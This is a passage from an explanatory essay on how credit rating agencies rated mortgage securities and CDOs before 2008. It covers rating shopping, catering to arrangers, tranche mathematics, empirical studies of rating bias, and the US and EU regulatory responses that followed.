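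Other documents are more ambiguous. An S&P employee wrote in March 2005 that the agency could have released a new mortgage model months earlier if it hadn't needed to "massage" some of the numbers "to preserve market share". Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a lack of staff and computing resources had delayed the model. An agency that underinvests in its models to protect its profits can produce bad ratings without trying to please any client.

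In June 2007, a banker at Merrill Lynch agreed to a fee that Moody's wanted, on the understanding that Moody's would help find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". A longer version of the exchange, which reached the subcommittee the day before its hearing, showed that Moody's had told Merrill that its analysis was independent of the fee. Without that statement, the exchange looks like an offer to pay for a better rating.

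Some employees also objected to bending the rules. One at S&P warned in June 2005 that changing criteria to win a deal put "the entire S&P franchise at risk", which is the reputational argument for honesty. Richard Michalek, a former senior credit officer at Moody's, testified that the threat of losing business, "even if not realized", had undermined the agency's independence. The emails show that employees felt commercial pressure and sometimes responded to it, but because the investigators chose them from millions of pages, they don't show how often that pressure changed a rating.

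### Weighing shopping against catering

Shopping among honest agencies is a poor explanation for inflated AAA ratings on CDOs. Suppose investors insist on two AAA ratings and the arranger can choose from three agencies whose errors average zero. The arranger will pick the two most lenient, but the cushion below the AAA tranche has to satisfy the stricter of those two. That agency's opinion is the middle one of the three, which is unbiased. If investors insist on Moody's and S&P, the arranger has to satisfy whichever is stricter, and the AAA tranche will on average be too small. About 85% of AAA CDO debt had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so honest ratings should have been too cautious on average.

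Single ratings were more common among residential mortgage tranches, so shopping probably did more harm there. Excluding home equity securities, about 14% of these tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample had only one rating. But the agencies would have had to disagree much more for shopping to explain the scale of the failure. The differences between S&P's and Moody's initial ratings of the same tranche had a standard deviation of 0.88 notches. If these differences came from independent errors, publishing the best of three ratings would raise a tranche's rating by only about half a notch on average, while Moody's downgrades of structured securities in the first nine months of 2008 averaged 5.6 notches. The agencies' private opinions probably differed more than their published ratings did, but they are very unlikely to have differed ten times as much, which is roughly what it would take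 for shopping to account for downgrades that large.

The freedom to shop still mattered, because without it the agencies would have had much less reason to cater to arrangers. Arrangers seem to have used it mainly as a threat. Moody's rated nearly all CDO deals, with a share of 98% or more in some quarters. When its share fell to 94% in the third quarter of 2007, an employee asked whether there was "any reason for concern". An agency that watches its market share this closely may give in to clients long before any of them leave.

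The measured amount of catering is also too small to explain the collapse. If S&P issued 7% more AAA debt than its model allowed, about 93% of that debt would have been AAA without any adjustment. By February 2010, agencies had downgraded 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, to below investment grade. Most of the failure must therefore have come from errors that the agencies' models shared, especially about house prices and how many borrowers would default together. Catering may have contributed to those errors too. If S&P delayed a stricter model to protect its market share, catering had already affected the model's results, and comparing ratings with those results would not detect it.

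## Building to the agency's model: collateralized debt obligations

Banks that arranged CDOs often knew what result an agency's model would give for a deal before they asked for a rating, because the agencies gave them the software. The banks could adjust the deal until it passed, and fill it with debt whose risks the model didn't capture.

### Turning risky bonds into an AAA tranche

A CDO is in effect a fund that buys a pool of debt and pays for it by selling tranches. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the idea with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The fund sells two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do.

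If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing and the junior tranche has a 19% chance. These add up to 20%, the same as the two bonds' 10% chances, so the total risk hasn't changed. Most of it now falls on whoever buys the junior tranche.

If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, as often as either bond alone. For cases in between, let p be each bond's probability of default and ρ the correlation between the defaults. The chance that both bonds default is

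p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

A larger pool can support more safe debt. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the debt is now safer than the bonds behind it. Real pools are much larger. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million deal from 2003 whose pool was mostly company loans. The pool's average rating was BB-, which is below investment grade, but 79% of the deal's debt and equity was rated AAA.

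### What sets the size of the AAA tranche

The size of the AAA tranche depends mainly on three inputs: the probability that each loan defaults, the correlation between defaults, and recovery, which is the share of a defaulted loan that lenders get back.

S&P assigned each loan a default probability based on its rating, maturity and type of debt. It then added assumptions about correlation and ran a simulation to estimate the probability of each level of defaults in the pool. AAA corporate bonds with a seven-year maturity had a default rate of about 0.14%, so S&P looked for the level of defaults that the pool had no more than a 0.14% chance of exceeding, which it called the scenario default rate. The median for AAA tranches of loan-backed CDOs was about 41%. The arranger then had to show, with a model of the deal's cash flows, that the AAA tranche would still pay in full if defaults reached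 the scenario default rate.

At this last step, the size of the AAA tranche depends on how much lenders recover after defaults. If 41% of the pool defaults and lenders recover half of what they are owed, the pool loses 20.5%. Ignoring interest, the AAA tranche can then be 79.5% of the deal. If lenders recover only 40%, it can be 75.4%. Coval and colleagues put past recoveries on senior unsecured US corporate bonds at 40% to 50%, so choosing a figure within that range could change the amount of AAA debt in a $300 million deal by about $12 million.

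Correlation was harder to estimate. Until December 2005, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.30 between companies in the same industry and zero between companies in different industries. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that analysts at the US bank Wachovia called the zero figure "outdated and implausible". S&P then changed the correlations to 0.15 within an industry and 0.05 between industries.

Small errors in these inputs can change a rating because default rates differ so little between investment grades. In the default history that Fitch used for its CDO model, AAA bonds defaulted at 0.02% a year and BBB- bonds at 0.75%, with eight other grades between them.

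### Designing deals with the agency's software

S&P gave arrangers its CDO Evaluator software for free, and Fitch offered a spreadsheet version of its model online. The CDO Evaluator's outputs included "excess collateral", the percentage of the pool that the arranger could remove and still have just enough support for a given rating. If the figure was 3% on a $500 million pool, the arranger could take out $15 million of assets without losing the rating. The arranger could also try other changes and run the software again, much as a developer can tune a model against an AI judge.

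Publishing a method also has the advantage that investors and outside experts can check it, but the arrangers had the most to gain from studying it.

Arrangers could also learn which risks S&P's model left out. For a given maturity and type of debt, the model took the probability of default from the rating alone. It therefore treated two BBB securities the same even if investors demanded a much higher yield on one, which suggests they thought it riskier. By choosing the one with the higher yield, an arranger could collect more interest without shrinking the AAA tranche.

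The debt that went into CDOs fits this description. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared the securities in 528 CDOs with others from a database of more than 84,000. The securities in CDOs had paid higher yields from the start, and their later downgrades were at least twice as severe as those of securities with the same initial rating outside CDOs. Even after controlling for initial yield and other visible features, the paper found that their downgrades were 50% to 100% more severe, so a careful buyer couldn't easily have spotted the worst securities.

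This shows that the debt in CDOs was unusually bad for its rating, but not that arrangers knew how bad it was. Some may have bought whatever debt had the highest yield. Either way, a model that doesn't account for yield will overrate a pool chosen for its yield.

Moody's diversity score also influenced what arrangers bought. It rewarded pools spread across sectors, so CDO managers bought securities from other sectors. Early CDOs of this kind held debt backed by aircraft, mutual fund fees and manufactured housing. From 2003 the pools shifted towards subprime mortgages, and Moody's adopted a new method that it said would better capture the risk of concentrated pools. Arturo Cifuentes, a specialist in structured debt, later told the Senate that the new method's assumptions seemed more relaxed, but called the evidence inconclusive.

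### How alike the deals became

If arrangers all build to the same model, their deals should look alike. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 531 CDOs backed by company loans, issued between 2000 and September 2007. All but one had an AAA tranche. The median AAA tranche made up 73% of its deal, and in half of the deals the share was between 68% and 75%. About 63% of the deals used one of four combinations of tranche ratings.

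Benmelech and Dlugosz suspected that arrangers used a standard template that achieved the highest ratings at the lowest cost. They also thought investors had encouraged arrangers to keep deals similar, because a new deal is easier to check when it follows a familiar pattern. Uniformity alone therefore isn't good evidence that arrangers were exploiting the agency's model.

These loan-backed CDOs also held up much better than mortgage CDOs. When Benmelech and Dlugosz wrote in 2009, agencies had mostly downgraded the middle tranches and left the senior ratings unchanged. Arrangers had used the same software for these deals, so building to a model doesn't always make the ratings unreliable. Their reliability depends largely on how wrong the model is about the debt in the pool.

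### When the pool is riskier than the model assumes

Suppose the agency's model assigns a 10% probability of default to every bond of a certain class. An arranger fills the two-bond pool with bonds from that class whose true probability is 15%. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche now has a 2.25% chance of failing, but the model's figure is still 1%.

The bonds are 1.5 times as risky as the model assumes, and the senior tranche is 2.25 times as risky. With three bonds, the most senior tranche's true risk is 0.34%, which is 3.4 times the model's figure of 0.1%. Adding bonds makes the senior tranche safer, but it also makes the model understate the tranche's risk by a larger factor.

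Arrangers could also pool junior tranches and divide them again, which made debt that was too risky for cautious investors look fairly safe. For example, the junior tranches from two separate two-bond pools might each have a 19% chance of failing, according to the model. A new senior tranche that fails only if both fail would then have a 3.6% risk, well below the 10% risk of the original bonds.

The table compares the model's figures with the true ones if each bond's probability of default is 15%. In the last column, all the bonds default together.

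| Chance of failing, % | Model | True, independent defaults | True, defaults coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bond | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Senior tranche | 1 | 2.25 | 15 |
| Junior tranche | 19 | 27.75 | 15 |
| Senior tranche made from two junior tranches | 3.6 | 7.7 | 15 |

Coval and colleagues tested the same idea on a more realistic scale. They simulated 40 CDOs, each with 100 bonds, and each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years. The junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. Under the standard assumptions, the senior tranche earned an AAA rating and the middle one earned BBB-. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the pool in the same way. The middle tranche of this second deal was also rated AAA.

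The repackaged AAA tranche was far more sensitive than the original AAA senior tranches to an error in the bonds' assumed probability of default. When the true probability was 10% instead of the assumed 5%, the original tranches lost only 0.01% of their expected value, while the repackaged tranche lost half. Even a rise to 7.5% lowered the repackaged tranche from AAA to the BBB range.

Mortgage CDOs repackaged tranches of existing mortgage securities. In the 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, the average pool held about 150 securities but was poorly diversified. About 70% of it was in home loans and another 19% was in other CDOs, which were themselves heavily exposed to housing. About three-quarters of the securities dated from 2005 and 2006. A national fall in house prices would hurt nearly all of these securities at once.

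### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Moody's and S&P sometimes allowed more AAA debt than their own models implied, so arrangers did not always have to stay within the model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share implied by its model. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points higher on average, and it was higher in 84% of the deals.

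The agency added most to the AAA share in deals where its model implied the smallest share. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-implied shares, the model implied an average of 42.6%, and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest model-implied shares, the AAA share was 85.3%, and the agency had added almost nothing.

The correlation between the AAA tranche size implied by the agency's model and the actual size was only 0.49. It would have been close to 1 if arrangers had simply sized each tranche to the model, so the deals looked alike partly because the agency exercised discretion.

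As in the comparison of Moody's and S&P, deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance didn't explain the adjustments. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 only 1.4% of AAA deals met the agency's own default standard for AAA. Most AAA deals met only the standard for AA. They estimated that the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its model and its standards. The lower rating would apply to the whole tranche, not just the added part, because all its holders share its losses.

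### Two departments with the same model

In a companion paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared two departments of one agency. The ratings department dealt with the arrangers and helped bring in business. The surveillance department monitored deals after the sale and had less reason to please anyone. Both used the same model, so any difference in their results had to come from the inputs.

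The surveillance department issued its first report on each of 355 CDOs within 180 days of the rating. Its measure of correlation was on average 14.9% higher than the one used for the rating. It rated the average quality of the pool at least one notch lower in 36.8% of the deals, and at least one notch higher in only 9.9%. With the surveillance department's inputs, 19.7% of the deals would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test, which was whether the tranche could survive the scenario default rate. The agency had not downgraded any of these tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

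Neither later changes to the pool nor the collapse of the mortgage market seems to fully explain the gap. Arrangers often finished buying the debt after the agency had rated the deal, so the final pool may have been worse than the one the ratings department assessed. But Griffin and Tang found the same gap in deals with complete or nearly complete pools, and in deals from before 2007, when the mortgage market began to collapse. Deals for which the surveillance department used a higher correlation later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that its inputs were better than the ratings department's.

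The difference in estimated risk was small. The average scenario default rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 32.5% to about 34%. If nearly a fifth of deals failed after this change, many of them must have passed only narrowly before it, as one would expect if arrangers had used the software to size their tranches.

The 12.1-point estimate is harder to interpret. In a conference draft of the companion paper, Griffin and Tang calculated that the higher scenario default rate would have reduced the average AAA share from 67.5% to 66.0%. Each figure is roughly 100% minus the corresponding scenario default rate, as if lenders recovered nothing from a defaulted loan. If the 12.1-point estimate uses the same calculation, part of the "adjustment" may be an ordinary allowance for recoveries and surplus interest.

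The loan-backed CDOs show how much this could matter. Their median scenario default rate of 41% would imply an AAA share of 59%, about 14 points below the actual median. Yet according to the arrangers' cash-flow models, the median AAA tranche could survive defaults of 48.5%, well above what S&P required. Recoveries can't explain everything, since the agency added almost nothing to the deals that did best in its model. Still, the 19.7% figure is better evidence of leniency because its test accounts for the deal's cash flows.

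### Loan information that the agencies underweighted

The CDO models used the ratings of mortgage securities as inputs, so mistakes in those ratings carried over into the CDO ratings. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, looked for such mistakes in 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans. They built a deliberately simple model of mortgage default using factors such as the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, and recent local house prices. For each deal, they used only data from before its sale.

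The ratings contained useful information, since deals with smaller AAA shares generally had more defaults. But deals that the simple model marked as risky did worse than their ratings implied. So did deals with many low-documentation loans, for which the agencies had to rely on borrowers' own reports of their income and assets. The ratings gave too little weight to information the agencies already had, even though Moody's had listed the main variables as inputs to its own subprime model.

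The agencies say an unprecedented fall in house prices caused the failure. Ashcraft and colleagues compared deals sold in the same quarter, so a shock that hit all deals equally can't explain their result. A fall in prices may affect riskier loans more than others, but the same pattern appeared in deals from 2001 onwards and in data that were public before the crisis.

After adjusting for risk, Ashcraft and colleagues found that the agencies became stricter between 2001 and 2004 and more lenient between early 2005 and mid-2007, when sales of mortgage securities peaked. In the second period, the loans became riskier, but the share of each deal with a high rating stayed about the same.

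Investors did little to correct these mistakes. The preliminary paper *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found that prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' power to predict defaults justified.

### The scale of the downgrades

Moody's downgraded structured securities 986 times in 2006, 8,109 times in 2007 and 36,880 times in the first nine months of 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. About 36,000 tranches were downgraded in 2007 or 2008, some more than once. AAA tranches accounted for 31% of the downgrades in 2008. Corporate bond downgrades were smaller even in a bad year for companies, averaging 1.8 notches in 2002.

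CDOs built from other structured debt did especially badly. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and agencies later downgraded 27 of them below investment grade. By February 2009, financial institutions had written down $218 billion because of these CDOs, or 42% of all their write-downs from the crisis. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an estimate that investors would eventually lose $420 billion on the $641 billion of CDOs issued before the crisis.

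A downgrade does not always mean a loss, however. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises later evidence that AAA subprime securities performed better than other parts of the market between 2007 and 2013. This casts doubt on the common view that the agencies helped to trigger the crisis by failing to recognise the risks of these securities. It also fits the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which a large error barely reduced the value of the original senior tranches but was disastrous for the repackaged ones.

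### Shared error, exploitation or favors to clients

The collapse has three main explanations, and there is good evidence for each of them.

One explanation for the mistaken ratings is honest error. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all used versions of the same statistical method, had little historical data on subprime loans, and underestimated how many borrowers could default together. The banks seem to have believed the ratings too. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of structured debt and Merrill Lynch wrote down $26.1 billion, and a bank that knew this debt was bad would hardly have kept so much of it. But the bankers who earned fees from the deals did not bear most of those losses. The error was also foreseeable. In 2003 the credit-risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai warned that models of this kind ignored the way a weak economy hurts many borrowers at once.

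Another explanation is that arrangers exploited models they knew well. This would explain why securities inside CDOs did so much worse than securities with the same rating outside them, which honest error alone does not. But it can't explain everything, because mortgage securities that never went into a CDO also suffered large downgrades.

The remaining explanation is that the agencies used their discretion to please clients. The most direct evidence is the surveillance comparison, in which both departments used the same model but the one closer to the clients chose more favorable inputs. But the effect on the average deal was modest, and the data came from a single agency.

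Honest error about housing and correlation probably did the most damage, and repackaging greatly magnified it. No study can give each explanation a fixed share of the blame, because the errors compound one another. In the two-bond example, suppose the true correlation is 0.5 instead of zero. This alone raises the senior tranche's risk from 1% to 5.5%. Choosing bonds with a true default probability of 15%, with the correlation still at zero, raises it to 2.25%. Together they raise it to 8.6%, which is 1.9 percentage points more than the two separate increases would produce, and neither error alone accounts for that excess.

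It is also hard to infer motives from the data. An agency might underweight the risk of low-documentation loans because its analysts were careless or because a stricter model would have lost it business, and the ratings would look the same. Ashcraft and colleagues thought the loosening of standards at the market's peak was consistent with theories of bad incentives, but called their results "not conclusive" on the point. Similarly, an arranger who bought the riskiest BBB securities may have been exploiting the model or just seeking higher yields.

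A better test would have an agency rate the same pools twice, once with a fee at stake and once without. The comparison between the ratings and surveillance departments comes closest to this, but it can't detect any leniency built into the model they shared.

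## The regulatory response after 2008

By 2013, the United States and the European Union had rewritten their rules for rating agencies. The main American law was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which covered financial regulation in general. It included a remedy for nearly every suspected fault, from secret shopping to the legal privileges of a high rating, but not for errors in the agencies' models, because Congress kept the ban on regulating the substance of ratings. The EU has a similar ban.

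### Sharing deal data with rival agencies

Before the crisis, an agency that refused to give a structured deal the desired rating lost the business, and investors never heard its opinion. In December 2009 the SEC tried to make such opinions public by amending Rule 17g-5, its rule on agencies' conflicts of interest. An agency may now rate a structured deal only if the arranger promises in writing to share whatever it gives that agency with the other NRSROs at the same time, through a website. The promise covers information for both the initial rating and later monitoring. A rival can then use the information to publish an unsolicited rating, which nobody has hired it to produce. The SEC expected these ratings to expose agencies that gave in to clients and to help the others resist pressure.

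Hardly anyone seems to have used the data. In their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025), the trade groups CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, which represent property lenders, mortgage banks and securities firms, ask the SEC to abolish the posting duty and say they know of no unsolicited rating since the rule took effect in 2010. Their members pay for the posting, so the groups have an interest in calling it useless, but if an unsolicited rating had been published, their opponents could easily point to it.

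Incentives explain most of this. An agency that issues an unsolicited rating does the same work as the hired agency but earns no fee. If its rating is lower, it may annoy a bank that could have hired it for the next deal. The SEC also discouraged agencies from viewing files without issuing ratings, by requiring an agency that opens the files of ten or more securities in a year to rate at least 10% of them.

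The trade groups also complain that arrangers now avoid phone calls with the agencies, because arrangers would have to write up and post what they said. This makes it harder to get quick feedback and "optimize deal terms". But before 2008 arrangers used such feedback to fit their deals to the agencies' models, so making it harder to get may be partly a benefit. The director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings has hinted at a review of the rule, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*.

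Two other measures dealt with shopping more directly. In June 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their initial review of a mortgage deal whether or not the arranger then hired them, and to publish which deals they had reviewed. Sales of new mortgage securities without government backing had nearly stopped by then, so the agreement applied to few deals. In October 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they did not end up hiring, but it never adopted the proposal.

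### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank targeted the regulatory licence by giving every federal agency a year to find the rules in which it relied on credit ratings, remove the references and substitute another standard of creditworthiness.

Since 2013, national banks have had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can pay, instead of consulting rating manuals as the 1936 rule required. Securities brokers can still deduct less for safe bonds when they calculate their capital, but they now use their own written procedures to decide which bonds are safe. For structured securities, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula based mainly on how many loans in the pool are behind on payments and how much of the pool takes losses before the bank's tranche does. Because the formula is published, arrangers can design tranches to suit it, as they did with the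 rating agencies' software.

Banks may still consult ratings, and many institutions not covered by section 939A still rely on them. State insurance regulators base capital requirements on ratings, and private investment guidelines and bond indices name particular agencies. Even the Federal Reserve used NRSRO ratings in 2020 to decide which corporate bonds it could buy during the pandemic, as Mandel (2020) pointed out in *Credit Rating Agencies*.

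The agencies' income did not fall after the federal rules changed, although it should have if it depended mainly on those rules. The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), which draws heavily on Partnoy's work, describes the large agencies as still among the world's most profitable institutions and their ratings as no more informative than before. It attributes part of the ratings' value to "sticky norms" that developed around the old rules. This would reconcile Partnoy's theory with the agencies' continued profits, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because investors who simply trust the agencies would behave in much the same way.

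### Suing over an opinion

The agencies had long argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, and that the US First Amendment protects it as free speech. The argument worked well for corporate bonds, whose ratings anyone could read. *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) reports that several courts rejected the argument for structured securities. The agencies had shown those ratings privately to small groups of investors, so the judges did not regard them as a matter of public concern.

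Even when an agency lost this defence, an investor still had to prove that the agency knowingly issued a misleading rating, that the investor reasonably relied on it, and that the rating contributed to the loss. Everyone knew that issuers paid for ratings, so plaintiffs needed evidence that this conflict had changed the ratings. Zhou and Kumar cite figures from Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund for debt rated A between 1980 and 2010. About 0.5% of the corporate bonds, none of the municipal bonds and 27% of the structured securities defaulted. Structured debt also brought in the most revenue before the crisis. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' claims, but it doesn't show what anyone at an agency knew.

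Some investors recovered money by suing the rating agencies. The pension fund CalPERS sued over investments of about $1.3 billion, and settled with S&P for $125 million in 2015 and with Moody's for $130 million in 2016. Dodd-Frank made such cases easier to bring by letting an investor start one with facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security. Even so, the International Institute of Law and Finance cites a search of federal court records that found only a handful of complaints against agencies between 2010 and 2016.

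### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

Congress also tried to put rating agencies in the same legal position as auditors. When a company sells securities to the public, it files an offering document with the SEC. An expert who consents to be named in it, such as an accountant, is liable under section 11 of the Securities Act if the expert's part is misleading. The investor doesn't have to prove intent, and to avoid liability the expert has to prove that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe what it wrote.

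Rule 436(g), which the SEC adopted in the early 1980s, shielded rating agencies from liability as experts. It also let an issuer print an NRSRO's rating in a registration statement without the agency's consent. Dodd-Frank repealed the rule in July 2010, with immediate effect.

S&P, Moody's and Fitch responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings in offering documents. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out and give it to investors separately. But another SEC regulation required sellers of securities backed by car loans and other assets to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Because these sellers couldn't legally omit the rating or print it without the agency's consent, the public market for their securities froze.

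Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help. On July 22, 2010, the SEC's staff answered with a no-action letter, which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the ratings out. The letter covered six months, and in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Other issuers relied on it too, and the market reopened.

The repeal is still law, but an agency does not become an expert under section 11 unless it consents to being named. The International Institute of Law and Finance has asked the SEC to declare that NRSROs are subject to this liability anyway. The SEC staff had a strong practical reason for the letter, since lenders depended on this market to finance car loans during a weak recovery. But acting so quickly removed any chance that an agency would accept liability to win the business. Congress had assumed that agencies would accept liability rather than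 lose clients, but most investors would accept only three agencies, so all three could refuse without losing business.

### Settlements with S&P and Moody's

The US Department of Justice sued S&P in February 2013, accusing it of defrauding investors by falsely presenting its ratings as independent and objective. S&P replied that such statements were "puffery", too vague for any investor to rely on. The judge let the case go ahead. In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017 Moody's paid almost $864 million to settle similar claims by the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published.

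Mandel describes the S&P case as a matter of a few incidents in which staff did not follow internal procedures, and finds that neither that case nor the Moody's case had enough evidence of fraud. Neither agency admitted breaking the law, but neither case reached a verdict, so no court ruled on whether the evidence was sufficient. The payments were large, and Moody's paid about a quarter of its 2016 revenue. They came roughly ten years after the ratings, when many of the people who had gained from the leniency had left.

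A smaller settlement is better evidence of whether the crisis changed the agencies' behavior. In January 2015 S&P paid $77 million to the SEC and two states over commercial mortgage securities it had rated in 2011. The SEC concluded that S&P had loosened its criteria to win business and had hidden the change from investors. This catering took place less than a year after Dodd-Frank passed. S&P also agreed not to rate the most common type of these securities for a year.

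### The board that would have assigned raters

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency that gave the initial rating on a structured deal. A new board, made up mostly of investors, would have selected an agency from an approved list for each deal. The board could choose at random or by rotation, and could consider past accuracy, but it could not consider the issuer's preference. Issuers could still buy further ratings.

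In the final Act, Congress replaced the amendment with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea first. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC then had to adopt the board unless it found that another system would serve investors better. But the section required the SEC to act only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate" and set no deadline for a rule.

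The SEC finished its study in December 2012. It compared the board with two alternatives, a stronger version of Rule 17g-5 and new ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never proposed a rule.

The study had warned that agencies might decline to join the list and that issuers could keep shopping for additional ratings. The second objection seems weaker, because even if an issuer added two flattering ratings to the assigned one, investors would still see a rating that the issuer hadn't chosen and couldn't suppress. A more serious problem was that investors' guidelines often name the big three, so a rating from an unfamiliar agency might not help sell the deal.

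Rewarding accuracy also posed a legal difficulty. The board would have to measure accuracy, and the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* included the question of whether doing so would interfere with the substance of ratings. Without a reward for accuracy, random assignment would remove agencies' incentive to please issuers but give them no incentive to be accurate. In the earlier condition for honesty, p × L > g, the gain from leniency (g) would fall nearly to zero, but so would the future income at stake (L), because the board would send each agency its share of deals regardless of performance.

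Opponents objected that issuers could not be sure the assigned agency was competent, and that appeals could delay a sale. The SEC was also under less pressure to act by then, because the market for new mortgage securities without government backing had shrunk to a fraction of its former size.

### The case for leaving issuers to pay

Mandel, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the alternatives have conflicts of their own. Someone about to buy a bond may prefer a low rating, because it lowers the price and raises the yield. After the purchase, the same investor would prefer the agency to be slow to downgrade. The SEC makes a similar point about agencies funded by subscriptions, which may know that an important subscriber is betting for or against a bond.

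An agency that sells its ratings to investors has to keep them from everyone else. If issuers pay instead, the agency can publish its ratings for free, and outsiders can check them against its published method. Households and regulators can also use the ratings to see how much risk a mutual fund or insurer is taking, which would be hard if only subscribers saw them.

If the government ran the approved list, it would have power over agencies that rate its debt. S&P downgraded the United States in August 2011 and later claimed that the Justice Department had sued it in retaliation. S&P found no evidence for this and withdrew the claim when it settled the lawsuit. But an agency that depended on the government for its assignments might well hesitate to make a similar downgrade.

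Mandel also argues that investors partly correct for shopping by demanding higher yields on debt with only one rating. As evidence that ratings remained useful, the paper shows that among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. This is a weak test, because the ratings would pass it even if half of all AAA securities and 90% of BBB securities defaulted. Nobody should have treated AAA securities with that default rate as safe.

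This defence's strongest point, about public ratings, supports publishing ratings more than it supports letting issuers choose their rating agency. Under the Franken amendment, issuers would still have paid, and the ratings could still have been public. Mandel's objections to assignment, which concern effort and measurement, are reasonable, but nobody has tested them on bonds because the SEC never ran a trial.

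### European rules

European lawmakers regulated the use of ratings more closely. Since 2009, agencies have had to register in the EU before banks and insurers there can use their ratings for regulatory purposes. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has been their sole supervisor since July 2011 and can fine them or withdraw their registration. In 2019 it fined three Fitch companies €5.1 million for breaking conflict-of-interest rules, including by rating companies with links to a Fitch shareholder. Like the SEC, ESMA can't interfere with the content of ratings or methods, but EU law requires agencies to test their methods against past results.

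In 2013 the EU added several requirements that Congress had not imposed:

- **Double ratings.** Anyone who wants a rating for a structured security must hire at least two independent agencies. Issuers must also consider a small agency, and record their reasons if they don't use one.
- **Rotation.** An agency that rates re-securitisations, such as CDOs made from mortgage tranches, must stop after four years for deals whose assets come from the same originator. It then has to wait for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years.
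- **Civil liability.** Investors and issuers can claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affects a rating.

The double-rating rule prevents an issuer from publishing an outlier rating on its own. But most AAA CDO debt already had two ratings before the crisis, and the second rating did not protect investors.

Rotation was a sensible response to agencies that grew close to large clients, since an agency that must leave in four years has less to gain from pleasing the arranger. But it has hardly been tested, because the market for re-securitisations, to which it applies, had almost vanished by 2013, and the EU banned most new ones from 2019. Agencies that rate corporate bonds don't have to rotate.

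The liability rule is also narrow, because an investor must show that the agency broke a listed rule, that the breach affected the rating, and that relying on the rating was reasonable. National courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so the same conduct could lead to different results in different countries.

### What SEC examiners find

Dodd-Frank created the Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and required its staff to examine every NRSRO each year to check whether it follows its own methods, manages conflicts of interest and keeps proper records. Since 2014 the SEC has barred anyone who takes part in sales from helping to determine ratings, in response to the kind of pressure recorded in the Senate's documents. An agency also may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, although the SEC temporarily exempted KBRA from this rule.

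The examiners have kept finding similar faults. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four of the smaller ones had failed to separate analysts from the business side. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that agencies were still breaking their own criteria.

In the 2024 examinations, eight of the ten agencies had at least one apparent breach. The SEC staff considered two of them especially serious. At one large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. A medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower for about five years, although several committees reviewed the rating in that time. Both agencies reported the problems themselves.

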